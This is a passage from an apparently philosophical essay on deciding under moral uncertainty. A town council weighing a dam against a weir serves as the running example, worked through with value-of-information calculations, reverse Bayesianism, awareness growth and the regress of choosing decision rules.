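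The main attraction of a permitted set for the council is that the choice between the permitted options can depend on something outside the ledger. If the set contained both the weir and waiting, the councillors could let the valley's families choose. But the councillors could also choose for a bad reason, and the named theories would still determine which options were in the set. A public body deciding about other people's homes also has a weaker claim to moral discretion than Sue has over her own money.

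### Looking back from each outcome

Hansson's hypothetical retrospection can help the council find missing considerations, though he designed it mainly for deciding under uncertainty. The agent imagines looking back on a choice from its possible outcomes and judges it by what she knew when she chose, so bad luck doesn't count against her. With minimax regret, she would instead judge the option by how things turn out.

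For each option, the agent looks for the possible future in which that choice would be hardest to defend, taking into account any rules she would have broken. She then picks an option she could defend in every future. If there isn't one, Kolker and colleagues would have her choose the option that is most acceptable in its most probable outcomes. Hansson's own, more cautious fallback is to choose the option whose least defensible outcome is the least bad, however improbable that outcome is.

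The councillors may find the dam hardest to defend if a historian later discovers the old promise in the archive. Their defence would then depend on whether they had looked for such a thing. If they had asked the clerk and interviewed the families, they could fairly say they had taken reasonable care. Imagining that later defence therefore gives them a reason to search before they know what they will find, which helps protect considerations that are not on the list.

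This protection is limited because the councillors judge their choice by the values they hold now. If they see nothing wrong in drowning a wild river, they won't imagine having to apologise for it. The program built by Kolker and colleagues also relies on someone to supply the possible futures, so it will leave out any that person didn't think of.

### Combining several perspectives

The council could also treat its ledger as one source of advice among several. Karnofsky contrasts sequence thinking with cluster thinking. A sequence thinker combines a chain of best guesses in a single model and accepts whatever follows. A cluster thinker weighs the conclusions reached from several perspectives and limits the influence of the uncertain ones.

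His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker estimates the lives saved per dollar by each. She halves the vaccine estimate twice to allow for weak evidence and poor management, and cuts the space estimate by 95, 75, 80 and then 95 per cent. This leaves a quarter of the first estimate and 1/8,000 of the second, so the space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high. A cluster thinker would count the calculation in the space charity's favour but not let it outweigh the vaccine charity's better record and expert support. She would give an uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as good as another no more weight than an equally uncertain argument that it is 10 times as good.

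Karnofsky's main argument for capping weights is that one missing item can ruin a long calculation. The economist Robin Hanson's case for having one's body frozen after death has ten steps, each with a probability of 50 to 80 per cent. If one step should have a probability of one in 100,000, or if Hanson has overlooked a step with that probability, his answer is too high by a factor of tens of thousands. Karnofsky also points out that successful forecasting systems usually combine several models and don't let one extreme result dominate. And people with impaired judgement can't rely on it to correct itself, so a drunk man with a clever argument for jumping from a height needs a fixed limit on how much such arguments can influence him.

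Caps can also produce strange results. Karnofsky accepts that a cluster thinker might give equal weight to the claims that one charity is better run and that the other's goal is 200 billion times as important. Cluster thinking is also harder to explain than a calculation, and so harder for others to criticise. Sequence thinking, which relies on a chain of estimates, makes assumptions visible and can lead to conclusions that conventional opinion would reject. Karnofsky at first resisted the conclusion that aid does more good in poor countries than in rich ones, but now regards it as extremely important. He thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, although he prefers cluster thinking for the final choice between given options.

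The council also has to decide which perspectives count as separate. It might weigh the dam's 3-point lead in the ledger against the families' objections, the poor record of older dams and the rule against eviction. But the ledger's eviction row already partly reflects that rule, and many of the families may be objecting for the same reason. Counting all three as independent points for the weir would repeat the error of double counting, so the council should ask what each one adds to the ledger. The families may add more than the engineers do. Karnofsky says that expert opinion often predicts which side undiscovered arguments will support, and the people who live in the valley are the experts on what it would lose.

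### When a limit is better than a low score

The council can treat eviction as a limit, which rules out clearing the valley however much harvests would improve, or keep it in the ledger with a score of −60. At a credence of 0.3, that score takes 18 points off the dam's total. A redesign that raised welfare by 20 points would make up for this, because both theories count welfare and 0.9 × 20 = 18. An engineer who keeps adjusting the dam to raise its total may well find such a redesign, and the gain may come from using up something that isn't in the ledger.

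A limit is the better choice when the council has more reason to trust the rule than the score. This is likely when the people scoring the options stand to gain, when the harms are hard to itemise, and when others need to know in advance what the council will not do. The council must also be able to tell when it has broken the limit. Eviction meets all these conditions. Counting a harm in the score works better when the harm is small and easy to repair, such as noise during building work, or when two limits conflict. If refusing to clear one valley would cause people in another to be flooded out, the council has to compare the two harms. It should also say in advance which emergencies would override the limit.

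An absolute ban on eviction would exclude the weir as well as the dam, because the weir would also force out a few families. Only the year's wait would be left, and it scores 15 points less than the weir on the named theories. If the council set the limit just above the number of families the weir would displace, it would be choosing the limit to suit the answer. It would do better to forbid moving people without their consent, since eviction is wrong largely because it takes away their control over their homes. The council could then offer terms to the few families in the way of the weir, or to the many in the way of the dam, though a single refusal would stop either scheme. If a family refused to make way for the weir, keeping to the limit would mean giving up those 15 points.

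## Acting now, inquiring further, and revising the list

The council can always put off its decision and look for more considerations. It could wait a year, commission a short study or hold another hearing. Each of these takes time or money, so the council needs some idea of what it might gain.

### What moral information is worth

MacAskill and colleagues adapt a standard calculation from decision analysis. They count an argument, an experience or an intuition as moral information if it should change someone's credence in a basic moral claim. Its value is the expected choiceworthiness (EC) of the agent's decision with the information, minus that of the decision she would make without it. If I₁ to Iₙ are the possible findings,

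Value = C(I₁) × (best EC given I₁) + … + C(Iₙ) × (best EC given Iₙ) − (best EC now)

where C(I₁) is her credence that she will get the first finding and "best EC" is the expected choiceworthiness of her best option. On this measure, information that couldn't change her decision is worth nothing.

In one of their examples, the head of a foundation has $10 million to give away. Malaria nets would provide 100,000 years of healthy human life, at $100 per year. A campaign against battery farming would let 380 million hens live outside cages. She is 99 per cent sure that the hens' improved conditions have no value, and has a 1 per cent credence that they are worth a hundredth of a healthy human year per hen. The campaign's expected value is 0.01 × 3.8 million = 38,000 years, so she should buy the nets.

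If she could find out for certain whether the hens matter, she would have a 1 per cent chance of switching to the campaign and gaining 3.7 million years. That chance is worth 37,000 years, which would cost $3.7 million to provide through nets. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $3.7 million to find out, or up to 27 per cent of her budget if the budget is fixed.

Moral philosophy doesn't provide certainty, so MacAskill and colleagues also suppose that she consults the philosophical literature and that the balance of argument there favors the correct view only some of the time.

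| Reliability of the literature | Her credence that hens matter if the literature says so | Value of consulting it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $3.7 million |
| 90% | 8.3% | $2.3 million |
| 75% | 2.9% | $0.3 million |
| 70% | 2.3% | Nothing |

At 70 per cent reliability, she would buy the nets whatever she found in the literature. The moral credences are invented, but the example shows that a question someone has almost dismissed can still be worth a large part of her budget. MacAskill and colleagues observe that foundations almost never spend money on such questions.

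### The council's inquiry

Suppose the council can commission a study of the valley's history and customs. It thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the study will reveal a consideration that takes 25 points off the dam's total and leaves the weir's unchanged. The dam would then be 22 points behind the weir instead of 3 ahead.

Without the study, the dam's expected lead over the weir is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−22) = 0.5 points. With the study, the council would build the weir if the consideration turned up and the dam if it didn't. Its expected lead over simply building the weir would then be 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 points. The study is therefore worth 2.7 − 0.5 = 2.2 points.

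A study that lowers the score by 1 point is worth doing, because the information is worth 2.2 points. Waiting a year for the same discovery is not worthwhile, because waiting scores 54 and the dam scores 72, a loss of 18 points.

Waiting wouldn't be justified even if the objection were more likely. If its probability were 0.5, the council should already prefer the weir, and the study would only prevent it from giving up the dam needlessly, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points. Information that can count only against the dam is always worth less than 3 points, because the council could build the weir instead, which scores only 3 points less. For the information to justify waiting, there would have to be a chance of discovering something that counted heavily against both schemes. If building nothing also scored 54, a discovery with a probability of 0.1 would have to lower each scheme's score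 by more than 180 points.

### When nobody can describe the finding

The council needs a list of possible findings to use the formula. The list can include the old promise once somebody has thought to ask about promises, but it can't include a consideration nobody has thought of. Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, points out that people can expect to think of new possibilities in general, but as soon as they consider a particular one, they have already thought of it. The 0.1 and the 25 can therefore describe only a class of findings, such as "something serious against the dam".

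The council can base such figures on its record of past discoveries. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that an agent count the months she has spent on ethical research, the times she changed her view, and how much each change affected the value of her decisions. If she has no such record, she can use other people's. Suppose the council has interviewed four groups of villagers. The first raised four new considerations, the second two, the third one and the fourth none. Another group of villagers will probably add little. But the council can't tell from these interviews how much the fishermen downstream would add, since nobody has interviewed them.

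Christian Tarsney objected that changes of view may reflect overconfidence rather than learning. MacAskill and colleagues agree that people probably overreact to new moral considerations, but point out that self-interest, conformity and attachment to the status quo also stop people from changing their minds when they should. The council could allow for the overreaction by counting only changes it still accepts some months later.

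Reversibility is another guide, and the council already knows that it could undo the weir more easily than the dam.

### Keeping options open

Option value is the extra value of a choice that leaves later choices open. Suppose the council could build the weir now and replace it with the dam later, and that the objection worth 25 points, if there is one, would come to light in the meantime. Compared with keeping the weir for good, building the dam now is worth 0.5 points, while building the weir and replacing it if no objection appears is worth 0.9 × (3 − k), where k is the number of points lost by switching. Building the weir first is therefore better than building the dam now only if k is below about 2.4 points.

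Replacing a new weir with a dam would almost certainly cost more than that. The council could keep its options open more cheaply by starting with an access road that both schemes need and leaving any evictions until last. If the study takes no longer than building the road, it won't delay the work.

The ability to reverse a choice has value only if someone will use it. If the town comes to depend on the weir's water, or no later council reviews the decision, the weir may be permanent in practice.

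Waiting can also close off options. MacAskill and colleagues note that someone who studies ethics for too long before choosing a career may lose some of the careers she was considering. While the council waits, the last villagers who remember the promise may die, or a grant may expire. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the council will lose the money for both schemes during a pause, leaving it with the score for waiting, which is 15 points below the weir's. That risk alone lowers the expected score of pausing by at least 0.2 × 15 = 3 points, which is more than the study is worth. A year under threat of eviction is also hard on the families. The ledger probably omits this harm, because its eviction row gives waiting a score of 0.

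### Revising the list when something new appears

Some discoveries change the scores but not the credences. If the clerk finds the old promise, the council might add a row that counts only under the eviction theory, with −25 for the dam and −5 for the weir. With the council's credence in that theory unchanged at 0.3, the dam loses 0.3 × 25 = 7.5 points and the weir loses 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so the weir now wins by 67.5 to 64.5.

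A new moral theory is harder to accommodate. Suppose someone at a hearing argues that the river has a claim not to be dammed, an idea no councillor had considered. The usual rule for changing credences, Bayesian conditionalization, doesn't cover this case. Under this rule, people who learn a fact adopt the credences they previously had conditional on that fact, but the councillors had never assigned any credence to the river theory. Philosophers call this kind of change awareness growth.

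Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for it called reverse Bayesianism. If people become aware of a new possibility and learn nothing else, their credences in the old possibilities should keep the same ratios:

C(X) ÷ C(Y) = C′(X) ÷ C′(Y)

where C is the credence before the change and C′ the credence after it. The council's credences of 0.6 in the welfare theory and 0.3 in the eviction theory have a ratio of 2 to 1. If it gives the river theory 0.1 and leaves "something else" at 0.1, the other two must share the remaining 0.8, so they get 0.533 and 0.267. The dam's lead on those two theories shrinks from 3 to 2.7 points, and the river theory reverses the decision if it puts the dam more than 26.7 points below the weir.

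The council could instead take 0.05 for the river theory from "something else" and leave the 0.6 and 0.3 unchanged. That also preserves the ratio, but the river theory would then have to put the dam more than 60 points below the weir. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't settle how much credence the new theory deserves or where it should come from. Taking some from the catch-all makes sense because the catch-all already covered the river theory. But if the surprise makes the councillors expect more surprises, they may want to raise the catch-all's credence again.

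### Refining an old entry and adding a new one

Pettigrew rejects reverse Bayesianism because of cases where people refine a possibility they already had in mind. In an example from Anna Mahtani, you are staying with Bob and hear someone singing in the shower. You have a credence of one half that it is the landlord and one half that it is Bob. Bob is a tenant, so your credence that a tenant is singing is also one half. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. On one version of reverse Bayesianism, "Bob" and "a tenant" must stay equally likely, which leaves no credence that the other tenant is singing.

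A more careful version applies only to the most specific possibilities on the list, but Pettigrew has a counterexample to that too. You know nothing about Jan's politics, so you give a credence of one third each to her being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. You then learn that there are two kinds of liberal. You might reasonably give each of the four positions a quarter, as you would have done if you had known about them all at first. Your credence that Jan is a liberal is then one half, and the ratio of liberal to conservative has changed from 1:1 to 2:1.

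The council would face this problem if it split its eviction theory into two versions, one on which eviction is wrong because it overrides people's control over their homes and another on which it is wrong because it destroys a community. If the 0.3 reflects how strong the councillors find the case for thinking eviction wrong in itself, the two versions should normally share it. If they chose the figure mainly because they were considering two named theories, they have reason to reconsider it. They also have reason to raise it if nobody had thought about the loss of the community before. Even a small increase, with a matching decrease for the welfare theory, could change the decision.

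Pettigrew contrasts refinement with expansion, in which someone adds a possibility that none of the old ones covered. Suppose you divide all your credence equally between Jan being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative, and then realise that she may be a leftist. With your old credences, you would have paid £1 for each of three bets, one on each position, that returned £3 if correct. You would break even if she held any of the three positions and lose £3 if she was a leftist, so you could never have gained. The council avoids this mistake because its list includes the catch-all "something else". Naming the river theory therefore refines that entry, even though the theory is entirely new to the councillors.

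### What survives of the case for keeping old credences

Pettigrew asks what six arguments for conditionalization imply about awareness growth. The arguments come in three pairs, each with one argument about practical benefits and one about holding accurate beliefs.

| Basis of the argument | Implication for refinement | Implication for expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the plan for changing credences that has the best expected results | None | None |
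| Avoid combinations of earlier and later credences that are certain to do worse than others | The old credence must be an average of the possible new ones | The same |
| Use the old credences to judge the new ones | Keep the old credences | None |

The arguments about plans fail because an agent's old credences don't cover the ways her awareness might grow, so she can't work out a plan's expected results. The averaging requirement still holds, but it is very weak. The council could cut its credence in the welfare theory from 0.6 to 0.1 on hearing about the river, provided it would have raised that credence to 0.9 after some other discovery, because 0.6 is a weighted average of 0.1 and 0.9 (0.375 × 0.1 + 0.625 × 0.9 = 0.6). The arguments that rely on the old credences are too strict about refinement because they rule out the reasonable change in Jan's case.

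Pettigrew's solution is that old credences have authority only as long as the agent still sees the world through them. New evidence seldom makes people abandon their old view, because they had usually considered that they might receive it. A new possibility does so more often, typically, in his account, when people realise that they would have started with different credences if they had known about it all along. The effect is usually local. For example, discovering that Jan may be a leftist is no reason to revise an estimate of the number of white rhinos.

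He thinks that no norm determines when people should stop relying on their old credences. This seems too permissive for a public body, which could use any surprise at a hearing as a pretext for dropping an inconvenient 0.3. But the councillors can use his description as a test by asking whether they would have chosen 0.6 and 0.3 if they had heard of the river theory at their first meeting. If so, they should keep the ratio; otherwise, they should set new figures and publish their reasons before recalculating the totals.

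### Deciding how to decide

The council must also decide how long to look for new considerations and which decision rule to use when it stops looking. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Lin points out that asking whether one has enough options, or which decision rule to apply, raises a further decision problem. That problem needs a method too, and so on without end. In daily life people stop somewhere, and the puzzle is what makes it rational to stop.

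Brian Weatherson holds that moral beliefs don't affect what people ought to do, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls externalism. This view avoids a regress that counts against his opponents. If a council that is unsure about morality needs a rule for handling its doubt, a council that is unsure about that rule seems to need another. Weatherson's opponents could end the regress by insisting that some rule applies whatever the council believes, but then it is unclear why they won't say the same about morality itself. They can reply that the council can at least follow a rule for handling doubt, though this helps only if the council doesn't doubt that rule too.

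Sepielli, in *Should You Look Before You Leap?*, distinguishes conscious uncertainty from the uncertainty he has about anything he wouldn't bet his life on. He wouldn't bet his life on what the strings on a guitar are, but he can play a chord without thinking about them. On a banjo, he is consciously uncertain what to do. He argues that people need a rule only for conscious uncertainty, so the regress of rules for choosing between rules stops when they no longer feel uncertain.

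Sepielli finds this solution unsatisfying. If a doctor has doubts about a child's medicine, a rush of confidence after a large coffee doesn't make her prescription less reckless. He thinks reflecting on rules reduces recklessness without eliminating it. Someone who acts without reflecting is usually taking some rule for granted, such as doing whatever is most likely to be right. By considering alternatives, she can drop the poor ones and give some weight to each of the others. That seems right, but it doesn't show how much reflection is enough.

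A calculation can sometimes show this. Suppose the council, leaving the catch-all aside, is equally confident in two rules. One scores each option by its expected choiceworthiness. The other, more cautious rule averages that figure with the option's lowest score. The rules rank the dam and the weir differently, so the council applies both again, this time to the scores they just produced.

| | Dam | Weir |
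|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | 80 | 76.7 |
| Cautious rule | 60 | 73.3 |
| Range after applying both rules to those two scores | 65 to 70 | 74.2 to 75 |
| Limit if the council continued for ever | 66.7 | 74.4 |

After one extra round, the ranges no longer overlap. Later rounds can only narrow them, so the council can choose the weir and stop, although it is still unsure which rule is right.

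The calculation works if there are finitely many rules and the council has the same confidence in them at every level. Each rule must also score every option on a common scale, never jump when the scores change slightly, and always give an answer strictly between the highest and lowest scores it combines. Maximin fails this last condition because it always returns the lowest score. If the council had 1 per cent confidence in maximin at every level and the rest in expected choiceworthiness, repeated rounds would eventually lower the dam's score to 40 and the weir's to 70, the scores maximin gives them. If it also gave some confidence to a rule that always returns the highest score, the range of scores would never shrink. Since serious people defend maximin, the calculation doesn't solve the regress in general.

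### A stopping rule

Lin argues that people can rationally stop once further deliberation is no longer obviously better than acting. As a working rule, the council can compare the downsides of each round of inquiry with what it could gain. Suppose again that there is a 0.1 chance of a hidden objection worth 25 points against the dam, but a round of interviews has only an even chance of finding it if it exists. Finding it would leave the council 22 points better off.

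| Rounds so far that found nothing | Chance that the objection exists | Value of another round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.1 points |
| 1 | 5.3% | 0.6 points |
| 2 | 2.7% | 0.3 points |
| 3 | 1.4% | 0.15 points |

If each round subtracts half a point, the council should hold two and stop if it finds nothing in either. It needn't plan further ahead, because each unsuccessful round makes the next one less valuable. But this applies only if every round reaches people whose views the council hasn't heard.

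The even chance of finding the objection is a guess, and the council could spend months improving it. But a better guess is useful only if it helps the council judge how to search, and a search for objections only to the dam is worth less than 3 points in total. The council should therefore set an end date and a budget well below that value before it starts. If the decision rules it takes seriously still lead to different choices when the budget runs out, it should choose the weir, which it could more easily undo. It should also record what would make it reopen the question, such as an objection large enough to change the result, and delay any evictions until the last date on which reopening the question could still help the families.
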